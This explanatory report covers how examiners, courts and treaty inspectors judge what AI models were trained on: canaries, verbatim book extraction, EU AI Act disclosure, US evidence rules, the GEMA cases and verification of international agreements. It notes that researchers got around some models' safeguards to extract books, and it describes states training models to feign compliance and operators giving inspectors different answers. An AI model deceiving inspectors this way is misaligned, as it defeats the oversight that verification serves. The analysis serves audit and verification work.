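If the publisher's string ranks first out of 1,000, p = 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001. If it ranks twelfth, p = 0.012. These p-values are valid whatever else was in the training data and however the developer trained the model, because the publisher chose the string at random and nobody has a reason to write about it. The examiner doesn't need to find similar texts or retrain a model.

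The likelihood ratio also depends on how often models that trained on the page rank the planted string first. If half of them do, compared with 1 in 1,000 models that never saw the page, a first-place ranking has a likelihood ratio of 500 (0.5 ÷ 0.001). The publisher should report how many models it tested, because even if none of 20 models saw the page, there is a 2% chance that at least one ranks the string first.

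The publisher has to deposit the list and the choice with a third party beforehand, as with the key for marking a model's answers. A positive result doesn't show whether the developer got the page directly or second-hand.

A poor rank is much less informative than a good one. The developer may have stripped hidden text or deleted strings that looked like noise, and a string that appeared only once may have had too little effect on the model to detect. Repeating the string on many pages should increase the effect, but developers commonly remove duplicates when preparing training data. Canaries also can't help with books and articles that developers collected before anyone thought to add one.

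An owner can also watermark a whole text with a secret key, as Anthropic could with Claude's answers. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such a watermark when as little as 5% of the training text contained it.

### Verbatim reproduction

If a model recites a page of a book, that is far better evidence that the book was in its training data than the model's claim to have read it. Zhang and colleagues explain why with a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate, which they get by dividing the number of prompts tried by the number of plausible continuations. If an examiner tries 1,000 prompts and a passage could have continued in a billion equally likely ways, the limit is about one in a million. Real continuations are never equally likely, but their number grows so quickly with length that coincidence soon stops being a reasonable explanation.

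The limit does not hold when the text is predictable or the prompt reveals it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* gives examples of passages that models could complete even after researchers had removed them from the training data, including a list of consecutive dates, the alphabet and the terms of American presidents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the passages a small OLMo 2 model had memorised were software licences and other standard wording. Examples like these would not help a novelist argue that a model was trained on their book, or help its developer defend against that claim.

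Researchers usually require a model's output to match a text for at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that examiners should also measure how often the model completes similar texts that it can't have seen. They asked OLMo 2 32B for only the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. The model gave the exact continuation for 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of passages from later articles, so a ten-token match had a likelihood ratio of only about 4.

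Their test gives each passage a p-value based on its rank among the comparison passages, much as the canary test does. The test's false-positive rate is reliable only if the comparison passages are similar to the tested passage and new to the model. This matters less for long and unusual passages, because coincidence is very unlikely even when the comparison passages are a poor match.

### How much of a book models reproduce

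*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers are known to have used. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles. It had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, and the researchers got it to produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel.

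Commercial models are harder to test because their developers try to stop them from reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of these models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

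| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, so the percentages don't show which models memorised more. Most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though they had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of which were still in copyright in the United States.

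The length of the reproduced passages is better evidence that a text was in the training data than the share of the book they cover. GPT-4.1 reproduced 821 words, more than 20 times the conventional minimum, which is very strong evidence that it trained on that passage. This doesn't show that it trained on the rest of the novel, or which copy its developer used. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' cutoffs, and none of the models could continue it. One book is a small control group, but a model would be extremely unlikely to reproduce 100 words of a text it hadn't trained on.

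*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports a much larger effect, with fine-tuned commercial models reproducing up to 85–90% of some books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) says that people involved in existing or planned lawsuits have asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, and argues that its measurement is invalid. The measurement counts any run of five matching words and pools the matches from 100 attempts at every passage. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a capable model could sometimes rebuild a short phrase from words in the summary.

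Cooper co-wrote both of the other book studies, so has a professional interest in how people measure memorisation. But the paper's figures support the criticism. In 24 of its 243 results, it reports that a model had memorised 20% to 51% of a book, even though the model produced no matching passage longer than 20 words. One of its control runs, which it describes as showing almost no extraction, scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The paper also reports single passages of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine. An examiner could rely on those passages and ignore the percentages.

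### What failure to reproduce a text shows

A model's failure to reproduce a text is almost no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. In the Wikipedia trial, OLMo 2 failed to continue 92.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 98.2% of those it had not. A failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.94 for training, which would lower a 50% probability that the model trained on a passage only to about 48%. Those continuations were ten tokens long, and models complete longer passages even less often.

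A model may also have memorised a passage without ever being likely to produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on passages from books and found that a 50-token continuation could stand out from comparable unseen text even when its probability was only around 10⁻²¹, and for some books as little as 10⁻²⁷. Nobody could run the model often enough to see such a passage appear, so an examiner who has only generated text would find nothing. With access to token probabilities, the examiner can calculate the passage's probability directly.

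Safeguards can hide memorised text too. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of the Harry Potter novel, so its 4.0% result may reflect its refusals more than its memory. Later training also weakens the effect of earlier documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted near the start of the training stage retained at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end of that stage. The official post-training weakened the effect much less, leaving 89% of the average.

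A failed extraction is more informative when the examiner knows that the same method works on comparable texts. If the method recovers long passages from nine of ten novels that the developer admits using, and the novels were about equally common in the training data, then failure on an eleventh is about a tenth as likely if the developer trained on that novel as if it did not. The failure would be reasonably good evidence that the developer did not use it.

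## Using the evidence in audits and legal disputes

Few kinds of evidence bear on all five claims about a model's origin, so an auditor or a court will usually need to combine several. The table shows the most each kind can do. "Prompt" means it can justify an inquiry, "corroborate" means it can add weight to other evidence, and "carry" means it can support a finding by itself. The access the examiner needs is in brackets.

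| Evidence | Identity | Descent | Distillation | Training texts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Prompt (text) | Prompt (text) | Corroborate, if controls exist (text) | Prompt (text) | Prompt (text) |
| Served-model test | Carry (text and a trusted copy) | Prompt (text) | Corroborate, by ruling out routing (text and public weights) | No bearing | No bearing |
| Weight comparison | Corroborate (weights) | Carry (both models' weights) | No bearing | Prompt, by pointing to a parent's data (both models' weights) | Corroborate, by showing reuse (both models' weights) |
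| Distillation test | Corroborate (text) | Prompt (text) | Corroborate (text or token probabilities); carry, with a planted mark (text and the owner's key) | Prompt (text) | No bearing |
| Data test | No bearing | Carry (token probabilities and the parent's training order) | Corroborate (token probabilities) | Carry, with a canary or a long verbatim passage (token probabilities or text); otherwise corroborate | Corroborate dates (text) |
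| Developer records | Carry (serving logs) | Carry (training records) | Carry (training data) | Carry (training data) | Carry (training logs) |

A self-report isn't enough to establish any of the five findings. Even a correct name may come from the system prompt. Self-reports are most useful on the question of distillation, where an examiner can at least measure how often models with known histories output the same name.

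Developer records can support all five, but only if they are genuine and complete. They can also contain honest mistakes, as when the documentation for a Pythia model named the wrong version of its training data. An examiner who has records and a test should therefore use each to check the other.

### Combining results

Suppose a model calls itself Claude and also writes like Claude, and each fact has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the claim that the developer trained the model on Claude's outputs. Multiplying them to get 16 is correct only if the two facts are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether the developer trained the model on Claude's outputs, learning that it calls itself Claude doesn't change the probability that it writes like Claude.

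That condition probably fails here. An undistilled model whose pretraining text contains many of Claude's answers could pick up both the style and the name from them. These invented figures show how much this matters:

| | Of 1,000 distilled models | Of 1,000 undistilled models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself Claude | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Writes like Claude | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Does both | 240 | 50 | 4.8 |

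The general rule is

combined ratio = ratio for the first fact × ratio for the second fact among models that show the first

Among the models that call themselves Claude, 240 of the 400 distilled ones (60%) also write like Claude, as do 50 of the 100 undistilled ones (50%). The writing style therefore contributes a ratio of only 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, and the combined ratio is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8.

With a prior of 30%, the name alone raises the probability of distillation to 63%. Adding the style raises it to 67% if the calculation accounts for the overlap between the two. Multiplying their likelihood ratios, 4 by 4, would give 87%, but that counts most of the effect of the same web text twice.

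To avoid this, an examiner can count how often known models show both features together. If there are too few known models for that, it is usually safer to give a number only for the stronger result and describe the weaker one in words. The calculation should also include results that count against the claim, because a party that runs six tests and multiplies only the ratios from the two that succeeded will get a large number whether or not the claim is true.

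Whether two facts are independent also depends on the alternative explanation. If the alternative is ordinary web text, a mark planted in Claude's outputs adds a great deal to the evidence from the name, because the mark has nothing to do with how often web pages mention Claude. But suppose the developer admits training on Claude's outputs and says it bought them from a reseller. The name, the style and the mark would then all be about as likely as if the developer had collected the outputs itself, so each would have a likelihood ratio near 1, as would the three combined. Account records and invoices could distinguish the two explanations.

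### What developers must disclose in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation covers where the data came from, how the developer selected it, and how much computing power and time the training took. Developers of open-weight models must also publish the summary, but they are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

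The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers every stage of training and asks for the following:

- the names of the main public datasets;
- whether the developer licensed private data from rightsholders, and a description of private datasets from other third parties;
- the names of the developer's web crawlers, when they ran, and the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content (less for small companies);
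- whether the developer used data from its own users;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, particularly through distillation, and which models on the market generated it.

The last item is the most useful in a dispute over distillation. A developer that trained on Claude's answers and omitted Claude from its summary could breach the Act, although the Act doesn't prohibit distillation itself. The summary is less useful to a novelist, because it lists websites and collections rather than individual books. It might also describe a purchased set of chat transcripts only in general terms, as third-party data.

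Some gaps in the public summaries are lawful. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. A company that modifies somebody else's model has to describe only the data it added, and under the Commission's guideline it takes on these duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor says the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total computing power, so Cursor's modification would have used about three times as much as the base, well over that threshold.

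The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to request information and documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay doesn't directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

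Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on August 24, 2026. They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a large number of requests on copyright. The EU commissioner responsible would not tell Euractiv which companies had received the requests.

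### Choosing which records to request

The Office can't read everything. Lawfare cites a report that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A model's statement about itself can help the Office decide where to look first.

| What the model says | Records to request | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
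| It gives a rival's name | Post-training examples containing the name, datasets bought from third parties, accounts with the rival | Chat transcripts in scraped web pages |
| It completes a rival's dated identifier | Saved API logs and the scripts used to clean them | Public code containing the identifier |
| It claims to have learned from a publisher's books | Purchase and download records for those books | Reviews, or an answer that most models give |
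| It knows of events after its stated cutoff | Collection dates for each dataset, including post-training data | Search results added to the prompt |

The cleaning scripts could be particularly revealing. A script that replaces "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout a set of answers would be much better evidence than any statement generated by the finished model.

A weak self-report can still help an auditor decide what to inspect first. Suppose a developer used 40 datasets and an auditor thinks exactly one contains undisclosed answers from Claude. Each dataset starts with a 2.5% chance of being the one. If the model's answers quadruple the odds for a dataset of customer-service chats, its chance rises to about 9%. That is far too low for a finding, but it justifies opening that dataset first.

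An auditor should also examine some datasets that the model's answers don't point to. Otherwise, a developer that removed a teacher model's name from its data would escape attention, while one that overlooked a few scraped transcripts would be fully investigated.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission must state the purpose of a request and specify the information it wants. It can ask a developer directly whether the developer trained on Claude's outputs, including outputs bought from others. The developer can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. Because the model faces no such penalty, the developer's answer has some evidential value that the model's own answer lacks.

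Leads can also come from people. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with model developers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on the models. An engineer who prepared the training data will usually be a better source of information about it than the model.

A private auditor has none of the Office's powers and gets only the access the developer agrees to give, so it should negotiate the right to search the post-training data before the audit begins. If the developer refuses, the auditor can still test the model, but its report should not imply that it has checked the records.

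### Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay

In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT answered yes for many of them, and the instructor told the class that the students who submitted those essays would get no credit. Several students were near graduation.

ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other users, so it could not look up the answer. When other people pasted in the instructor's own writing, the reply was that ChatGPT could have written that as well. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT claimed authorship of 80% of essays by people and 85% of its own, a claim would have a likelihood ratio of 85 ÷ 80, or about 1.06.

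The instructor asked ChatGPT about each essay twice and treated two claims of authorship as proof. But the two answers were not independent, because they came from the same model given the same essay. If ChatGPT tends to claim authorship of any fluent essay, a second claim adds almost no evidence.

The university said that no student had failed or lost the chance to graduate over the accusation. ChatGPT's answers could not show whether the students had used it, but other evidence resolved some of the cases. Some students cleared themselves with the editing histories of their documents, which showed the essays being written over time, and one admitted to having used ChatGPT in the course.

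### A model's statement in a US court

US courts have formal rules for excluding weak evidence, but those rules fit a model's self-report rather poorly. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters in the case more or less probable, which means any likelihood ratio other than 1 is enough. A judge may exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, and a screenshot in which a model appears to confess is an obvious candidate for exclusion.

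**Hearsay** is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what the statement says. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

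This leaves a gap when a non-expert witness repeats what a model said. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Bellin proposes treating such statements as hearsay, which would let courts use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which to admit.

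Under Bellin's proposal, a model's statement "I was trained on your textbook" would probably be hearsay if a publisher offered it to prove that the model was trained on the textbook. But a hearsay rule should not exclude an expert's report that the model gave this answer in 30 of 100 trials while similar models never did, because the expert would be using the answers as a trace of training, which doesn't require them to be true.

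Courts don't treat an opposing party's statements as hearsay, so an accuser might also argue that the model's statement is the developer's own. This argument is strongest when the developer deliberately trained the model to give that answer, and much weaker when the model names a rival, which the developer almost certainly didn't want it to do.

**Authentication.** The party offering a screenshot has to show that it is what the party claims. Furman's report describes the usual standard as low, requiring enough evidence to support such a finding. A person who saw the answer on the screen can normally provide that evidence. How much a witness has to prove depends on how the party describes the screenshot. It is easy to support a claim that it shows what Kimi's website displayed on July 17, but a claim that it shows what K3's weights produced also requires evidence that the service was running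 K3 with no hidden prompt.

Under Rule 902(13), a certificate from a qualified person can authenticate a computer's output without live testimony. The committee emphasises in its draft notes that this shows only that the output is authentic. A model's statement about its training could still be false.

The committee is also considering a rule for deepfakes. A party who alleged that generative AI had fabricated a piece of evidence would first need to support the allegation. The other side would then have to show that the evidence was more likely than not authentic. The draft might not cover a fake screenshot of a chatbot, because anyone can make one without generative AI by editing the text on a web page in an ordinary browser.

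Expert testimony about a model's origin must satisfy Rule 702. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule also applies to any AI tool the expert relies on, such as a classifier that attributes text to a model.

Some tests of a model's origin would be easier for experts to defend than others. The shuffling test for shared weights has a false-alarm rate that follows from the mathematics, and the opposing side can repeat the test if the weights are public. SCOUT has published error rates, but its developers measured them on small models and nobody else has replicated them. An expert who said only that a model "sounds like Claude" could not give an error rate.

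### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies, but it does not clearly apply when a party submits an AI system's output without an expert. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence whenever the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony.

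Most public commenters thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much, and some saw no need for a rule yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Furman's committee responded with a revised draft that applies only to artificial intelligence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge can accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It also requires the party offering the evidence to notify the other side in advance.

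The notes to the revised draft suggest questions for a judge to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. The answers to most of these questions would count against a self-report. Kimi K3, for example, stopped calling itself Claude within three days, so a court that relied on Moonshot's service could not have reproduced the earlier answers.

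Whether the draft would cover a self-report is debatable. A court could reasonably treat a model's account of its training as an expert opinion from a source with no demonstrated expertise, because determining which texts influenced a model requires technical analysis. The argument against coverage is that "I am Claude" resembles an ordinary witness stating their name, which requires no expertise, although a person knows their name from experience.

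Rule 707 is not in force, so as of December 2026 judges still have to work with the older rules. The committee decided on May 7, 2026, not to recommend it for now, and the Standing Committee, which oversees the process, sent it back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. The revised version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Furman's committee planned to consult technical experts at its autumn meeting, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

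### The authors' complaints against OpenAI

The rules of evidence matter less at the start of a US lawsuit, because a complaint only has to make a plausible allegation. In June 2023 the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in California for training on their books without permission. Sarah Silverman, Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey filed a similar suit the next month. Lawyers in both cases asked ChatGPT to summarise the books, attached the summaries to the complaints and argued that ChatGPT could produce them only because OpenAI had trained it on the books. Silverman's complaint acknowledged that the summaries got some details wrong.

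The inference was weak for well-known books because their plots also appear in reviews. The complaints also cited OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which listed two large collections of books from the internet, Books1 and Books2, among the model's training data. This statement by the developer about its own records made the allegation considerably more plausible.

Another complaint, filed by Julian Sancton in November 2023, relied on a direct self-report, quoting ChatGPT as confirming that his book *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* was in its training data. An examiner would want to know how often ChatGPT gave the same answer about books that didn't exist or came out after its training ended.

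In the California cases, no court had to decide whether the summaries proved that the books were used for training. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss most of the claims, but not the main one, that it had directly infringed copyright by copying the books for training. The judge dismissed several of the other claims in February 2024, and the main claim went ahead to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant records.

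In discovery, OpenAI asked the authors for the prompts and results behind the summaries, including attempts that had failed to produce what the lawyers wanted. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand over the failed attempts, but the district judge reversed that order in August 2024. The district judge held that the lawyers' unused prompts were protected because they revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case. Only the prompts and answers used in the complaints had lost that protection.

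The ruling may be sound law, but it leaves the court with a sample selected by the lawyers. Three accurate summaries are weaker evidence if the lawyers asked for 50 than if they asked for only three. A party can make its results more convincing by having the expert who will testify run a fixed set of questions and report every answer. US civil procedure already requires such an expert to disclose the facts and data considered in forming an opinion.

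The authors gained much more from OpenAI's records. In September 2024 the two sides agreed that the authors' representatives could inspect training data on a computer without internet access, in a secure room at OpenAI's offices. The representatives could then search the data for particular books instead of inferring from a summary that the books were there. The cases later moved to New York, where a court combined them with similar suits.

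Discovery also showed that OpenAI had downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and had deleted the resulting datasets in 2022. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal communications about the deletion. Nobody could have learned about the downloads or the deletion by questioning ChatGPT. A pirated copy of a book can have the same effect on a model's weights as a purchased e-book.

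The source of a copy can also determine the legal outcome. In a separate case that authors brought against Anthropic, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies. Download records were far better evidence of how Anthropic had obtained the books than Claude's outputs were.

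### GEMA v OpenAI

A German court gave outputs a larger role, though on a different question. GEMA, which licenses music for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. It had given ChatGPT simple prompts, such as requests for the lyrics or chorus of a named song, and had received the text exactly or with small changes. On November 11, 2025, Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

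The court held that the model contained the lyrics because it could reproduce them, even though its weights hold no separate file for each song, and that this counted as copying under German copyright law. Germany's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying texts to analyse them, covered the preparation of the training data but not the lasting copy in the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, disclose how far it had used them and what it had earned, and pay damages, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*.

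The passages of the judgment translated by datenrecht.ch record that both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training, and Klos (2025) reports the same. The remaining question was whether the model had memorised them. The court treated the admitted training and the matching output together as prima facie evidence that it had, meaning evidence that is sufficient unless the other side rebuts it. Meese writes that the comparison convinced the court "even without knowledge of the specific training data", but because training was agreed, the judgment does not establish that matching outputs alone prove it.

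If the developer denied the training, the outputs would also have to serve as evidence that it took place. A full verse in response to a song's title would still be strong evidence that the lyrics had reached the model, but not of where the developer got them. The court noted that when the training data is unknown, examiners can measure how confidently a model predicts a text. The experiments on membership inference show that this kind of evidence needs careful controls.

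The simplicity of the prompts also affected who was liable. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT merely strings together probable words and that its answers vary. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the company controlled the model, but accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provoked an answer. A claimant who uses elaborate jailbreaks may find more memorised text, but may also weaken the claim that the developer is responsible for the output.

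The judgment is not final. The case is now on appeal before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

On July 31, 2026, the same regional court reached a similar conclusion about Suno, an AI music generator. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that Suno's training on the songs was again undisputed. GEMA's prompts contained each song's title, its lyrics and a description of the style, so lyrics reappearing in the output would not have been evidence. The court relied instead on melodies and other musical elements that were not in the prompts, and found the matches too long and complex to be coincidence.

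GEMA entered the same prompt between four and 176 times, depending on the song. The court did not think that repetition steered the output, but more attempts make a coincidental match more likely. If an unrelated model had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a given match, 176 attempts would raise the chance of at least one to about 1.7%. For a long melody the starting probability should be far lower, so the court's conclusion is reasonable. A claimant with a short or conventional tune would find it harder to rule out coincidence.

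Suno also argued that publishing the training summary required by the AI Act fulfilled its copyright obligations. The court disagreed, holding that the summary exists to help rightsholders enforce their rights and doesn't replace a licence. This judgment isn't final either.

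## Using the evidence to verify international agreements

In the Munich cases, the defendants did not dispute what they had trained on, and a US court can order a company to hand over its records. A government that wants to check another government's AI models has neither advantage unless the two have agreed to inspections. The governments' promises determine what the inspectors would have to establish.

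### Promises and the claims behind them

| Promise | Origin claim it turns on | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a size limit | Method, and descent if the run started from existing weights | How much computing power went into the weights |
| No training on certain data | Training texts | Whether a whole class of text, such as code for cyberattacks, was in the data |
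| No use of certain methods | Method | Which algorithms the developer ran, and for how long |
| Only declared models in use | Identity | Whether the running model is the one on the list |
| No covert distillation | Distillation | Whose outputs the developer trained on |

Limits on the size of a training run usually apply to its total number of arithmetic operations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have been over the 10²⁴ limit.

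A size limit can fail if it ignores distillation. DeepSeek trained its 7-billion-weight student of R1 on about 800,000 samples. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per sample, the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives 6 × 7 billion × 4 billion, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about a sixtieth of the size at which monitoring would begin. The agreement could close this gap by also counting the operations used to train the teacher and the Qwen weights that the student started from, but inspectors would first have to establish that the student came from both.

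### Proposals as of December 2026

The detailed texts are proposals by researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight of them and find that most rely on variants of the same measures, such as tracking chips and inspecting data centres. Scher and colleagues propose putting a council led by the United States and China in charge, but they acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will for this did not exist. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent is START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons and agreed on detailed ways to check compliance.

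Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is much less specific. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30, 2026, that Britain would seek agreement on it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
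- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement sets no size limit and describes no inspections. Questions about a model's origin would probably come up under the third guardrail, since experts need to know that the model they assess is the one in use. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

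Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

### When the other side is a state

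A state that has signed an agreement knows in advance what inspectors will look for, so it can train its models to give answers that suggest compliance. It can also show inspectors one model while running another, and it can refuse to hand over the weights. By contrast, a company in a lawsuit usually trained its model before anyone sued, and a judge can punish it for hiding evidence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why querying a country's public models is a weak check. Querying reveals nothing about models the country keeps private. The operator may recognise inspectors by their prompts or internet addresses and give them different answers. And a model's behaviour may not show how it was trained, which is often what the agreement is about.

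Refusing an inspection is itself evidence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares it to refusing a financial audit and treats it as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an agreement can make refusal a separate violation.

How strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends on how often compliant states also refuse. Suppose that 80% of violators would refuse to show their weights, and 40% of compliant states would refuse because they fear theft. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of only 2. If inspectors offered a method that kept the weights secret, and 80% of violators but only 5% of compliant states still refused, the ratio would be 16. Protecting the inspected state's secrets therefore also makes a refusal more informative.

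### Denials and admissions

If an inspector asks a state's model whether its developers broke the agreement, the model is about equally likely to answer no whether or not they did. A violating state would train its model to give this answer, for instance by fine-tuning it on documents that describe a lawful training run. A compliant state's model would also answer no, because its developers would want it to and because most text about the model describes them as compliant.

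An admission looks more promising as evidence. Courts give extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interest, because people seldom make false claims that damage themselves. A state has a strong reason to remove admissions from its model, so it is unlikely to have invented one that appears anyway.

But this rules out only one way the admission could be false. A person who confesses normally knows what happened and expects to suffer for saying it, whereas a model may have no information about its training, and its answer carries no penalty. The admission could still be an accident, like the wrong names many models give when asked what they are. It could also come from text a rival planted on the web for the state's developers to scrape, such as fake transcripts in which the model confesses.

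These invented figures show how the value of an admission changes with each added source. The sources are assumed to be separate, so their rates add up.

| Possible sources of an admission | Violators' models that admit | Compliant states' models that admit | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traces of the forbidden training | 2% | 0% | No upper limit |
| The same, plus accidents | 3% | 1% | 3 |
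| The same, plus planted text | 7% | 5% | 1.4 |

If there are accidents but no planted text, 97% of violators' models and 99% of compliant states' models would deny a violation. A denial would lower the estimated probability of a violation from 10% to 9.8%, and an admission would raise it to 25%. If a rival might have planted the text, an admission would raise it to only about 13%.

How often a model makes a false admission by accident depends heavily on the subject. Models often name the wrong developer as their own, so false admissions of distillation may be common. An admission that a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations would be more unusual, but a model has no way to count operations, so the number must have come from a text or a guess.

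Inspectors can look for planted text with the same web searches and control models used to check any other self-report. Public accusations, such as the White House's against Moonshot, can unintentionally have the same effect as planted text.

A model is less likely to state specific details by accident, but a rival can plant those too. For example, its spies could learn the code name of a secret training run and put it on thousands of web pages. If the model trains on those pages and later repeats the name, the rival can present the spies' report and the model's answer as two sources, even though both came from the spies.

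An admission may therefore justify an inspection, but it is too weak to justify a finding of a violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tests of a model's abilities a similar role. An unexplained jump in ability can show inspectors where to look, but it can't establish that anyone did forbidden research.

### Chip records and weight snapshots

Shavit's scheme relies on the fact that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It has three parts.

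Software built into each chip pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip records a hash of this snapshot, a short code that is practically impossible to reproduce from different data. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew it could load innocuous weights just before each snapshot.

At the data centre, the developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to weights matching that hash. The two sides check this on an offline computer that both trust, so the inspectors never see the data.

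In the supply chain, an international body keeps a register of who owns each chip. This is feasible because few factories can make these chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023.

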